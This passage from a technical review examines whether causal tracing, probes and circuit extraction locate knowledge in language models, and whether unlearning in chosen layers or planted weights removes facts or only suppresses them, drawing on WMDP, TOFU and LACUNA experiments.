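The experiment refutes the idea that tracing an individual fact shows which layer to edit, but not the idea that tracing measures where a run carries information about the answer. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing are suited to different questions, and they credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The result is also compatible with facts having definite locations. The team suggests that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, as S could in the invented network.

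They tested only GPT-J and a smaller model, with short English prompts, so larger models may behave differently.

### Successful edits at random locations

Researchers also reason in the other direction, taking a successful edit as evidence that they have found the right component. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines this inference using a method for making a model more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B to tell true answers from false ones. It then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a fixed vector to their outputs. This worked much better than editing 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$) and seemed to show that the selected heads were special.

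However, the fixed vectors came from the same activations that the method had used to select the heads, so they may have been poor edits for any other head. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best edit for each set of heads $H$:

$$\mathbf{r}' = \mathbf{r} + \langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{o} \rangle \sum_{h \in H} W_h\,\mathbf{b}_h$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the hidden state after the attention layer, $\mathbf{o}$ holds the outputs of all the layer's heads, and $W_h$ is the output matrix of head $h$. The vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}_h$ are learned. With these edits, random sets of 16 heads were often as effective as the selected set, and both came close to the result of training the attention output weights in every layer.

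Even a single head could be enough. Of 24 heads chosen at random, five matched the full training, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample was representative, between 70 and 430 of the model's heads would each be enough (95% interval), so no head is the only one that works.

The edits may not be fully local. Each one writes only through the chosen heads, but its strength $\langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{o} \rangle$ depends on the outputs of every head in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore be using information about truthfulness that other heads computed. A single fact might also be easier to locate than truthfulness, which is a general tendency.

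The original inference is still wrong, even with both caveats. A researcher who tried only one head, and picked one of the five, would have found a highly localised edit with a near-optimal effect, but would have been wrong to call that head the location of truthfulness. The experiment also shows that a random control can mislead when the edit suits the selected components better than the random ones. A fair comparison requires the best edit for each set of components.

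### Looking a fact up and passing it on

The choice of component can still affect how thoroughly a model forgets. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) compared components that look up a fact with components chosen for their effect on the output. Their main dataset contains 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the hidden states and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. For a second dataset of more varied facts, they first found the components that write the answer to the output, and then the MLP layers that feed those components. They used causal tracing and a faster approximation of it to choose the components they compared with these lookup layers.

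The team then trained each selection to give a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes. The traced, lookup and random selections all contained the same number of parameters. The training, done in three models with seven to nine billion parameters, used one prompt format, and the results differed mainly when the test used another. On multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer more often than the others, by a margin of more than 40%. Editing the traced components often worked no better than training the whole model.

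Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the true sports returned to as much as 63% after edits to traced components, but only to about 20% after edits to lookup layers. Guessing among three sports would give about 33%, so the models with edited lookup layers presumably still gave many of the false sports they had learned. Those edits were therefore durable, but the original facts may still have been present, masked by strong new associations.

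Probes gave a similar result. After the traced components were edited, a probe on the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly. Editing the lookup layers reduced the probe's accuracy more than editing any other selection did. This evidence is less independent than the relearning test, because the team had used probes to choose the lookup layers.

Guo and colleagues' explanation matches the invented network. They suggest that tracing tends to select shared components like R, which turn retrieved facts into answers. Training those components blocks the answer in one format, but the model can reach the fact by a different route in another format. Consistent with this, when the team learned masks that switch off individual weights, the masks for traced components and for the whole model fell more heavily on the answer-writing parts than on the lookup layers.

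The results support specificity, since edits to the lookup layers had slightly fewer side effects on similar facts. They are also evidence against the idea that any selection of the same size would work as well. But the relearning comparison depends only on the experiments with 16 and 64 athletes. When the team edited every athlete in a sport, the remaining half was too easy to guess, and on the second dataset the facts did not return with any selection.

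### Comparisons with random components of the same size

A size-matched random control applies the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen components. It checks whether a result depends on which components the researchers chose or only on how many.

In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) used this control on vision-language models that had learned facts about invented people. They ranked the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by causal tracing and applied NPO to seven of its 28 layers at a time. The table shows how often the model then gave correct facts about the people it was meant to forget and about the others.

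| Layers updated | People to forget | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| All | 60.0% | 73.5% |
| MLP, largest tracing effects | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| MLP, middle tracing effects | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| MLP, smallest tracing effects | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| MLP, random | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention, around its tracing peak | 74.0% | 76.5% |

The random layers produced the most forgetting, but the model also lost its knowledge of everyone else. The advantage of the top-ranked MLP layers is therefore specificity, and a control that reported only forgetting would have led to the wrong conclusion.

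The attention result is another reason for caution about tracing. Attention had a strong tracing peak at the last token, yet updating the layers around that peak lowered accuracy on the people to forget by only 10 points. Ko and colleagues think that attention mostly gathers information that the MLP layers have already retrieved. More training might have blocked more answers, as retraining R would, so the result does not rule out attention as a place to edit.

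The success of the top-ranked MLP layers does not necessarily conflict with the findings of Hase and colleagues. They asked whether tracing predicts the best layer for each separate fact, whereas this experiment used average effects over many people to choose one set of layers. Tracing could fail at the first task and still help with the second.

The comparison has weaknesses. Each result comes from a single run, and all the sets apparently had the same training settings. Gentler training might have done less damage to the models with random layers, just as better edits made random heads competitive in Wang and Veitch's experiments. The team also excluded the first two layers from its own selection, so if the random set included one of them, that alone might explain some of the damage.

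To test sufficiency, the same team took two versions of another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and copied weights from the one that had learned about the people into the one that had not. Copying only the MLP weights produced about 80% of the gain from copying both MLP and attention weights, and copying only the attention weights produced 58%. The two add up to well over 100%, so their contributions overlap, possibly because the model has more than one route to the same facts. Some of the gain may also come from learning how the answers are phrased. Copying weights from a model trained on different people in the same format, a control like the one Nief and colleagues used, would show how much.

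Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, looked for the components behind the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. They paired each hazardous question $x_h$ with a harmless one $x_b$ on the same topic and swapped the activations of one module $l$ at a time:

$$C_l^{\text{nec}} = \mathbb{E}\left[s(x_h) - s(x_h;\, h_l^h \leftarrow h_l^b)\right], \qquad C_l^{\text{suf}} = \mathbb{E}\left[s(x_b;\, h_l^b \leftarrow h_l^h) - s(x_b)\right]$$

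Here $h_l^h$ and $h_l^b$ are the module's activations on the two questions, and $s$ is the score of the correct answer minus the average score of the other options. The first quantity measures how much the answer's score drops when the module gets its activation from the harmless question. The second measures how much the hazardous activation raises the answer's score on the harmless question. Das and Roy add the two with equal weight, so a high total can come from a module that is necessary, sufficient or partly both. A module could also score highly because it carries information about what is being asked, without holding the knowledge needed to answer.

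In three models with roughly four to eight billion parameters, the top fifth of the modules accounted for 47% to 58% of the total effect. This is far more than an even spread would give, but it leaves about half of the effect in the rest of the network. Intervening on the top-ranked modules generally lowered WMDP accuracy more than intervening on random sets of the same size. The gap shrank as the sets grew, as one would expect, since a large random set is likely to include some of the important modules. To compare a chosen set with $R$ random ones, Das and Roy use

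$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random sets with at least as large an effect}\}}{R + 1}$$

If none of 99 random sets matches the chosen one, $p$ is 0.01.

This is fairly good evidence that the chosen modules matter more than typical ones, which bears on necessity. It is weaker evidence of specificity, because the random comparison measured only the fall in WMDP accuracy, which would also fall if the model were broken. The full method preserved other abilities well, lowering Qwen3-8B's average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% while keeping 95.8% of its general performance, compared with 87.4% for gradient ascent at a similar level of forgetting. But the full method also steers its updates away from directions that matter for other tasks, so this result can't be attributed to the choice of modules alone.

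Beating random sets also does not show that the chosen modules are the only ones that hold the knowledge. Suppose a model has 200 modules and five of them hold a duplicate copy. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five modules from 200, so a hundred random draws would almost certainly miss the duplicate. A better check would be to disable the chosen modules and search again in the rest. Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that effective forgetting does not require the particular parameters that localisation selects. *LACUNA* (2026) provides a testbed for measuring how precisely methods locate knowledge.

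### Circuits that shift during training

All these methods map the model before the update and use the map to decide what to train. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, investigated whether the map stays accurate. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on various tasks and extracted the circuit for each task repeatedly during training. If $I_{ij}$ is the effect on the output of intervening on the connection from component $i$ to component $j$, the distance between the circuits before and after training is

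$$D = \sum_{i,j} \left| I_{ij}^{\text{before}} - I_{ij}^{\text{after}} \right|$$

which the team scales to make tasks comparable. The circuits shifted considerably, even for tasks that the model had already mastered. Attention shifted much more than the MLP layers did.

Training only the 800 components in the original arithmetic circuit worked better than training the whole model, but not noticeably better than training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP. Restricting the update therefore helped, but using the circuit to choose the components added little. When more components were selected, the set chosen using the circuit did outperform a random one, perhaps because the larger set included parts that became important only later.

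The team then compared the same three choices for unlearning the WMDP biology questions. The table shows the forgetting scores converted to accuracy, and its last two columns show how far the circuit shifted.

| Components trained | WMDP biology | General questions | Attention shift | MLP shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.5% | 46.7% | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Random | 28.4% | 44.1% | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Original circuit | 26.4% | 45.7% | 1.05 | 0.74 |

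Training the original circuit produced slightly more forgetting and slightly less damage than training random components. Chen and colleagues attribute this advantage to factual knowledge depending mostly on MLP layers, whose circuits change less, so the original circuit stays useful for longer. When they made the model unlearn a pattern-copying skill that depends mostly on attention, training the original circuit and training random components gave almost identical forgetting scores, 0.955 and 0.952.

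The biology result only weakly supports this explanation. The two-point difference is not much more than the sampling error on a test of about 1,300 questions, and both scores are so close to the 25% expected from guessing that there was little room for a larger gap.

Some of the apparent movement in attention may also be measurement noise. When the team trained the whole model to unlearn biology, circuits extracted from two samples of the same task's data had a rank correlation of 0.96 for MLP components but only 0.78 for attention. A less reproducible map will seem to change more between two measurements, even if the network stays the same. Comparing the shift during training with the distance between two maps of the unchanged model would show how much of the shift is real.

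A further experiment suggests that at least some of it is. The team fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic and extracted the circuit from the result. They then went back to the original model and trained only the components in that later circuit, which worked substantially better than training those in the original circuit. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) similarly treats evidence about location as one input in choosing which parameters to update, and asks whether that choice should change later.

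The later circuit's better performance does not show that the original model stored anything there. Training its components may work well because the update builds something new in them, like the layer that cancels the answer in network B. To find out whether an update changed the components that originally supplied a fact, researchers can copy those components' new weights into the original model and check whether it still gives the answer.

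## Experiments in which the location is known in advance

Tracing, probes and circuit extraction each estimate where a model stores some knowledge, but nobody knows the true location to check the estimates against. Two methods that agree may share an error, and if they disagree, that doesn't show which one is wrong. Hase and colleagues note that many localisation papers check an estimate by editing the components it picks out, but Wang and Veitch found that random components can also pass that check.

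One way out of this circle is to put the knowledge in a chosen place. Researchers train a model on new facts but let only certain weights change:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the training loss on text $x$, $\eta$ is the step size, and the mask $m(x)$ is 1 for each weight that training on $x$ may change and 0 for all others. The frozen weights keep the values they had before training on the facts. If the facts are invented and impossible to guess, the frozen weights cannot encode them, so all the model's information about them must be in the planted weights.

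This is firmer evidence of a location than tracing can give, but the planted weights still rely on the rest of the network to recognise a name and carry the answer to the output. Some of the planted weights may contribute nothing.

### Where the idea came from

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted sentences in models to test localisation methods. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and chose models trained on older data. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the value vectors and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether each localisation method could identify the neurons corresponding to those vectors.

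All five methods did far better than chance. With 0.1% of the vectors planted in Pythia-6.9B, the best method found 46% of them when selecting 0.1% of the neurons, and 82% when selecting 0.5%. Random selection would find 0.1% and 0.5%. The best method learns which neurons can be switched off together while the model can still produce the sentence. A simpler method that ranks neurons by how active they are found 34% and 60%.

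In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) aimed to train models so that someone could later remove a capability by deleting a known part of the network. Their masks block the training signal at chosen points in the network, depending on the text. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they directed the signal from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

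They then deleted those neurons, repaired the model with a little ordinary training, and retrained it on two texts about hazardous biology. Its loss on other hazardous biology texts was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary web text. Excluding the 20 tokens barely changed the first figure (0.171), so the neurons had learned more than those tokens. The team calls this absorption. Once some neurons help to predict a topic, they also reduce the error on related text, which leaves less for other neurons to learn.

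### Existing localisation methods against random choices

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee and colleagues used planting to test whether knowing the location helps unlearning. They first compared three existing localisation methods without planting anything. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B on TOFU, with a tenth of its authors as the forget set, and applied NPO to the 10% of value vectors that each method ranked highest.

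Unlearning usually costs some retained knowledge, so comparing two models at arbitrary stopping points can be misleading. The team instead compared whole trade-off curves. They mixed the weights of the original model $\theta_o$ and the unlearned model $\theta$,

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta$$

and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. At each step they measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete by itself once it has seen the beginning. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the extraction strength is about 0.75. Plotting the strength on the retain set against 1 minus the strength on the forget set gives a curve, and the area under it is called AUES. A larger area means more forgetting for the same loss of retained answers.

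The other measure, MU95, is TOFU's forget quality at the point where the model's usefulness has fallen to 95% of its starting value. The published values are negative, so they are evidently logarithms of p-values. Values closer to zero are better.

| Value vectors updated | AUES, Llama | MU95, Llama | AUES, OLMo2 | MU95, OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
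| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random vectors did best in every column. Activations ranks vectors by how strongly the forget-set text activates them, while MemFlex and WAGLE use gradients from both the forget set and the retain set. The team had adapted MemFlex and WAGLE to rank value vectors, which could have put these methods at a disadvantage. But WAGLE also did not beat random choices when the team ran it in its original form, on individual weights.

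### Unlearning in the planted region and elsewhere

These methods may have failed because they found the wrong vectors, or because the right vectors are no better for unlearning. To separate the two explanations, Lee and colleagues planted the forget set in three steps:

1. They trained all the weights of a pretrained model on the retain set. The result is an exact retain-only model.
2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set.
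3. They unlearned the forget set by updating either the planted vectors or a different random 10%.

They did this with NPO, DPO, RMU and WGA, a form of gradient ascent that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently. The table shows averages over five random seeds, each with its own choice of vectors.

| Model | Method | AUES, random | AUES, planted | p | MU95, random | MU95, planted | p |
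|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.61 | −10.33 | −10.00 | 0.46 |
| Llama | NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.71 | −9.45 | −8.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama | DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.66 | −13.26 | −13.60 | 0.68 |
| Llama | RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.37 | −13.75 | −13.64 | 0.39 |
| OLMo2 | WGA | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.64 | −13.88 | −13.77 | 0.56 |
| OLMo2 | NPO | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.52 | −14.19 | −14.33 | 0.72 |
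| OLMo2 | DPO | 0.561 | 0.568 | 0.36 | −13.62 | −13.52 | 0.57 |
| OLMo2 | RMU | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.62 | −12.95 | −13.62 | 0.57 |

The planted vectors did better in nine of the 16 comparisons and the random ones in seven, with all p-values above 0.3. A smaller experiment with invented phone numbers and email addresses, using NPO and three seeds, gave an AUES of 0.482 for the planted vectors and 0.473 for the random ones ($p = 0.44$).

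The team concludes that effective unlearning does not require changing one particular set of parameters. A model unlearned in the random region still contains every planted vector unchanged, so by construction its knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. Yet it scored as well as a model whose planted vectors had changed. Either unlearning in the planted region also only suppressed the facts, or AUES and MU95 cannot distinguish suppression from removal.

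Step 2 changed only the planted vectors, so resetting them to their earlier values would have restored the retain-only model exactly. None of the four methods found this solution. The best MU95 in the table is −8.56, while a p-value of 0.05 would appear as −1.3 or −3.0, depending on the base of the logarithm. At that level of usefulness, every model in the experiment was still easy to tell apart from the retain-only one. These four methods therefore gained little from knowing the location, but a better method might gain more.

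### Matching the layers directly

Ordinary unlearning losses give little guidance about what each value vector should become, so in a follow-up on Llama, Lee and colleagues trained the output of every MLP layer to match that of the retain-only model. This gives much more detailed guidance, and updating the planted vectors could in principle achieve a perfect match. Updating random vectors still reproduced the retain-only model's outputs about as well as updating the planted ones.

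This is possible because an MLP layer adds up its value vectors, weighted by their coefficients $m_i$, so changes to some can offset changes to others. Let $P$ be the planted vectors in a layer, $\Delta\mathbf{v}_i$ the change that planting made to vector $i$, and $R$ the random vectors. Unlearning can cancel the planted change by finding changes $\boldsymbol{\delta}_j$ to the random vectors such that, on forget-set text,

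$$\sum_{j \in R} m_j\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_j \approx -\sum_{i \in P} m_i\,\Delta\mathbf{v}_i$$

A tenth of all value vectors provides many opportunities for this cancelling, since many of them will be active on any given text. The result resembles network B in the Bergen example, except that the cancelling happens within a single layer. The follow-up compared one choice of planted vectors with three random choices, so it shows that such cancelling is possible but not how reliably it works.

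### What a null result with five seeds can show

The p-values are weaker evidence about the choice of location than they seem. For AUES, Lee and colleagues randomly swapped points between the two trade-off curves and counted how often the difference in area was at least as large as the real one. All the points on a curve come from mixing the same two models, so they are not independent observations. The test also does not measure how much the result would change with a different choice of vectors. Lee and colleagues did not use the differences between seeds to compute the p-values.

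The published averages allow a rough comparison by seed. For NPO on Llama, the planted vectors were ahead on MU95 by an average of 0.89, and the average absolute difference was 0.90, so they must have been ahead in practically every seed. A paired t-test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.05, compared with the published 0.31. This is still not good evidence for an advantage, because chance would produce about one such result in 16 comparisons. For NPO on OLMo2, the random vectors were ahead just as consistently, though only by 0.14.

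The same figures give approximate 95% intervals for the advantage of the planted vectors in AUES. The interval with the highest upper bound, for WGA on Llama, runs from about −0.02 to +0.035. By comparison, the unlearning methods differ from one another by more than 0.1. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from the right location on this measure, but a small one could easily have gone undetected.

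### LACUNA

LACUNA, a testbed from July 2026, led to a seemingly opposite conclusion. It planted personal details of invented people in two open models, OLMo2-1B and OLMo3-7B, by continuing pretraining on a mixture of neutral text and profiles. Each group of profiles had its own mask covering 5% of the model's weights. The masks do not overlap, and they consist of single weights scattered at random through the network, not whole neurons or layers. With masks of 1% or 2%, the models did not memorise the profiles well enough to be useful.

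To measure whether an unlearning method changes the right weights, the team gives every weight a score, such as how far it moved or how much of the planted change it reversed. Precision is then

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{in}} = s_{\text{out}})$$

where $s_{\text{in}}$ is the score of a random weight inside the forget set's mask and $s_{\text{out}}$ that of a random weight outside it. A value of 0.5 means that the method did not distinguish between them. The team tried several kinds of score and used whichever gave a method its highest precision.

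They tested three existing methods. SimNPO can change any weight, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the network to change, and AlphaEdit changes the output matrices of a few early and middle MLP layers. The fourth method, OracleGrad, uses the known location by restricting gradient difference to the forget set's mask. The table shows results for email addresses. Its third and fourth columns give the share of answer tokens that each model still predicted correctly after unlearning.

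| Model | Method | Forget set | Retain set | Change on MMLU | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B | OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 7B | SimNPO | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
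| 7B | OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

OracleGrad has high precision by design, because it can only change weights inside the mask. Its precision is presumably below 1 because some of the masked weights hardly moved. The low scores of AlphaEdit and MemFlex count less against these methods than they seem to, because the planted weights are scattered evenly. About 5% of every large matrix belongs to the mask, so no choice of layers or modules could raise the score.

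Low precision does not show that the knowledge remained, either. A model retrained from scratch without the forget set would have none of that knowledge, but its weights would differ from the original model's throughout the network.

The team therefore added a resurfacing test. They fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about other invented people, whose profiles it had memorised but which were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. The fine-tuning data did not contain the forgotten details. The team then counted how many of 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once in 200 attempts.

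AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked email addresses for many profiles, SimNPO for fewer, and OracleGrad for the fewest. The team takes this as a sign that precise updates erase knowledge and imprecise ones only hide it.

The pattern did not hold everywhere. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the test as well as OracleGrad did, despite a precision of only 0.51 to 0.52. After unlearning with MemFlex, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers. The test was also generally less successful on the larger model, either because that model had forgotten more or because this simple attack works less well on it. SimNPO's robustness on the 7B model may be partly due to damage, since SimNPO lowered that model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of detail.

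The difference for email addresses may have another cause. Many addresses contain their owner's name, so a model could guess some of them in 200 attempts without having stored them, while guessing a phone number that way is practically impossible. Running the test on a model that had never seen the profiles would show how many leaks are guesses.

### Why the two results seem to disagree

Lee and colleagues found that the location hardly mattered, whereas in LACUNA the method that was given the location did best. But the experiments differ in almost every respect.

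| | Lee and colleagues | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| Where the forget set is | 10% of value vectors | 5% of single weights |
| Where the retain set is | All weights, including the planted ones | A separate mask |
| What the planted region is compared with | A random region, with the same unlearning method | Other unlearning methods |
| What counts as success | Forgetting with little loss of retained answers | Also few leaks after further training |

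The last row alone could explain the difference. If unlearning in a random region cancels the effect of planted facts without removing them, it can look perfect until further training disturbs the cancelling weights. Lee and colleagues did not retrain their models, so they would not have seen this. Location may well matter little for how well a model forgets but a lot for how long the forgetting lasts.

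The second row matters for retention. In LACUNA, the retained profiles have their own weights, which OracleGrad never changes, so it is not surprising that the model kept those profiles. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the planted vectors had already helped the model learn the retain set. Confining the update to those vectors protected the retained facts no better than confining it to any other tenth of the value vectors.

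The third row is the main weakness of LACUNA as evidence about location, because LACUNA does not include gradient difference on a random mask of the same size. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its loss, in how many weights it may change (5% rather than all), and in where those weights are. Any of these differences could explain its better results. Restricting an update to few weights may limit damage wherever they are, and gradient difference may suit this task better than SimNPO. So LACUNA shows that a method with access to the location can be precise and fairly robust, but it does not show that the access made it robust.

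Researchers could easily add the missing control by running gradient difference on a random 5% of the weights outside both masks, tuning it as carefully as OracleGrad, and repeating the resurfacing test. If that model leaked many more profiles than OracleGrad, the location would be the best explanation for the difference. If it leaked equally few, OracleGrad's result would be due to the loss or the small number of weights. Retraining the models of Lee and colleagues on part of the forget set and testing them on the rest would also answer this question, since those models already have the right control.

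### Whether planted knowledge is like ordinary knowledge

Ordinary training lets every text change every weight, so it may store knowledge quite differently from training that is confined to chosen weights. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to ordinarily trained models. They chose to train 10% of the value vectors partly because this worked about as well as training the whole model. The LACUNA models memorised noticeably less with masks than without, which suggests that unrestricted training would have used more of the network.

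Some evidence suggests that text memorised in pretraining is spread across layers. Chang and colleagues also tested their localisation methods on such text. In GPT2-XL, switching off 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers erased a memorised passage more effectively than switching off the same number of neurons in any single layer except one near the input. Switching off neurons in that layer also erased many other passages.

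The neurons that the localisation methods found also affected other memorised passages. Switching off the top 0.5% of neurons chosen by the best method in Pythia-6.9B lowered accuracy by 57.7 points on the target passage and by 14.7 on the others. But the five methods ranked in the same order on planted and natural text, so planted knowledge seems realistic enough for ranking such methods, at least for verbatim passages.

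How easily a model forgets also depends on how it learned. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared real faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, in models that process images and text. During unlearning, the models lost knowledge of the invented ones, which they had learned through fine-tuning, much faster. The paper suggests that fine-tuned facts are more isolated from the model's other knowledge. Famous people and places probably also appear far more often in the training data, which could by itself make them harder to forget.

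The kind of text memorised also affects how easily it can be removed without harming the model. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 that they repeated 128 times. In a second version, the repeated stories had random strings of tokens attached. Switching off the neurons that seemed responsible did less harm to the model when removing the random strings than when removing the ordinary stories. They argue that a model memorises natural text partly with the same mechanisms it uses for language in general. If so, LACUNA's licence numbers may be unusually easy to isolate, and TOFU's sentences about authors may be closer to ordinary knowledge.

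Planting can also change the network around the planted region. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model in which repeated stories could change only certain MLP neurons and all other stories could change only the rest. The model predicted new stories less accurately than a normally trained one. Deleting the neurons reserved for the repeated stories made its predictions even worse, although the other stories had never trained those neurons. The other neurons had come to depend on them during training, so restricting which weights a text can change does not stop the rest of the network from using those weights.

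A different training procedure can reduce this dependence. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) switch the planted region off whenever the model trains on text it should retain, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. They used this method to confine knowledge of biology to part of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then deleted that part. The model needed 92 million tokens of further training to return to its original loss on biology, compared with 13 million after RMU. A model trained on data without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science also needed 92 million, so deleting the planted region was about as durable as never having trained on the subject.

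Their smaller models learned English and Spanish stories. The team left some of the Spanish text unlabelled, so that it could change any weight, but it mostly changed the weights already reserved for Spanish. The share that leaked into other weights shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This shows that knowledge tends to gather where researchers have prepared a place for it, but an ordinary model may never form such a place.

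These doubts matter less for Lee and colleagues' experiment than for LACUNA. To show that successful unlearning doesn't establish where knowledge is stored, Lee and colleagues need only one case in which unlearning works equally well in the wrong place, and planted facts can provide one. The hope behind LACUNA is that unlearning will last longer if it targets the right weights. That depends much more on whether ordinary knowledge has a location compact enough to target.

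## Matching tests to mechanistic claims

Suppose that researchers retrain layers 12 to 14 of a 32-layer language model, and its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions falls from 64% to 25%. Their report concludes that the model stored its knowledge of hazardous biology in those three layers. At least four explanations fit the score:

- Removal: the three layers held the knowledge, and the update erased it.
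- Blocking: other layers still hold the knowledge, but the retrained layers stop it from reaching the output.
- Damage: the model has become worse at answering questions in general, or no longer answers in the required format.
- Second copy: the update erased the knowledge from the three layers and also blocks another copy elsewhere.

The table shows the expected results of seven tests under each explanation. An asterisk marks the tests that cannot distinguish the explanations.

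| Test | Removal | Blocking | Damage | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on adjacent topics | Stable | Stable, unless the block is broad | Falls | Stable, unless the block is broad |
| Other answer formats | Still at chance | May recover | Recovers if only the format was wrong | May recover |
| Relearning on independent facts | No more recovery than in a retain-only model | More | More, if training can repair the model | More |
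| Patching hidden states from above layer 14 into the original model | Answer lost | Answer may survive | Either | Answer may survive |
| Restoring the three layers* | Full recovery | Full recovery | Full recovery | Full recovery |
| Transplanting the original three layers into a retain-only model | It gains the answers | No gain | Either | It gains the answers |
| Same update on three random layers* | Either | Either | Either | Either |

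Restoring all three layers is certain to reverse the forgetting, because nothing else changed and the result is the original model. Restoring one layer at a time would at least show which part of the update mattered.

The random-layer control also can't show whether the original three layers held the knowledge, but for a different reason. If updating random layers works just as well, the original three may still have held it, since the experiments with planted facts showed that an update can block facts that lie elsewhere. If random layers fail, the original three are special, but perhaps only because they pass the knowledge on. The control is still worth running because it shows how strong the report's own result is as evidence.

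Relearning is the best test for separating removal from the other explanations. Here it also gives evidence about where the facts were stored, because the update left the other 29 layers unchanged. If the whole model has lost the facts, those 29 layers could not have held them on their own. But if the facts return, that doesn't show that the 29 layers held them on their own, because the three edited layers may have stored them all along and merely stopped retrieving them, like network A in the Bergen example.

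The transplant could settle that case, but it is hard to do for pretrained knowledge. Layers from two separately trained models may not work together, so a failed transplant means little unless the combined model still answers ordinary questions. One workaround is to train a copy of one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on the missing biology, then transplant only layers 12 to 14 from that copy into the original filtered model. The layers would work together, but the knowledge would come from later training and might be in different layers than after ordinary pretraining.

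### How far one result shifts the odds

Suppose the researchers run the relearning test and the unlearned model recovers no more than the retain-only model. The probabilities below are invented.

| Explanation | Probability before the test | Probability of this result | Product | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 20% | 90% | 18% | 64% |
| Blocking | 50% | 10% | 5% | 18% |
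| Damage | 10% | 30% | 3% | 11% |
| Second copy | 20% | 10% | 2% | 7% |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 28%. The odds of removal rise from 1:4 to 1.8:1, a factor of 7.2.

If the researchers repeat the test with a different sample of facts and get the same result, the second result adds much less evidence than the first. If knowledge remained and the first test missed it, the likely reason is a block that resists retraining, and the second test would probably miss it too. Suppose the second test finds nothing in 95% of cases where the knowledge is gone, and in 80% of cases where it remains but the first test missed it. The second result then multiplies the odds of removal by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises the probability from 64% to 68%. Multiplying by 7.2 again, as if the two tests were independent, would give odds of 13 to 1, or 93%, which is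 too high.

Patching has different weaknesses. If it finds no answer in 90% of the first group of cases and 40% of the second, the factor is 2.25 and the probability rises to 80%.

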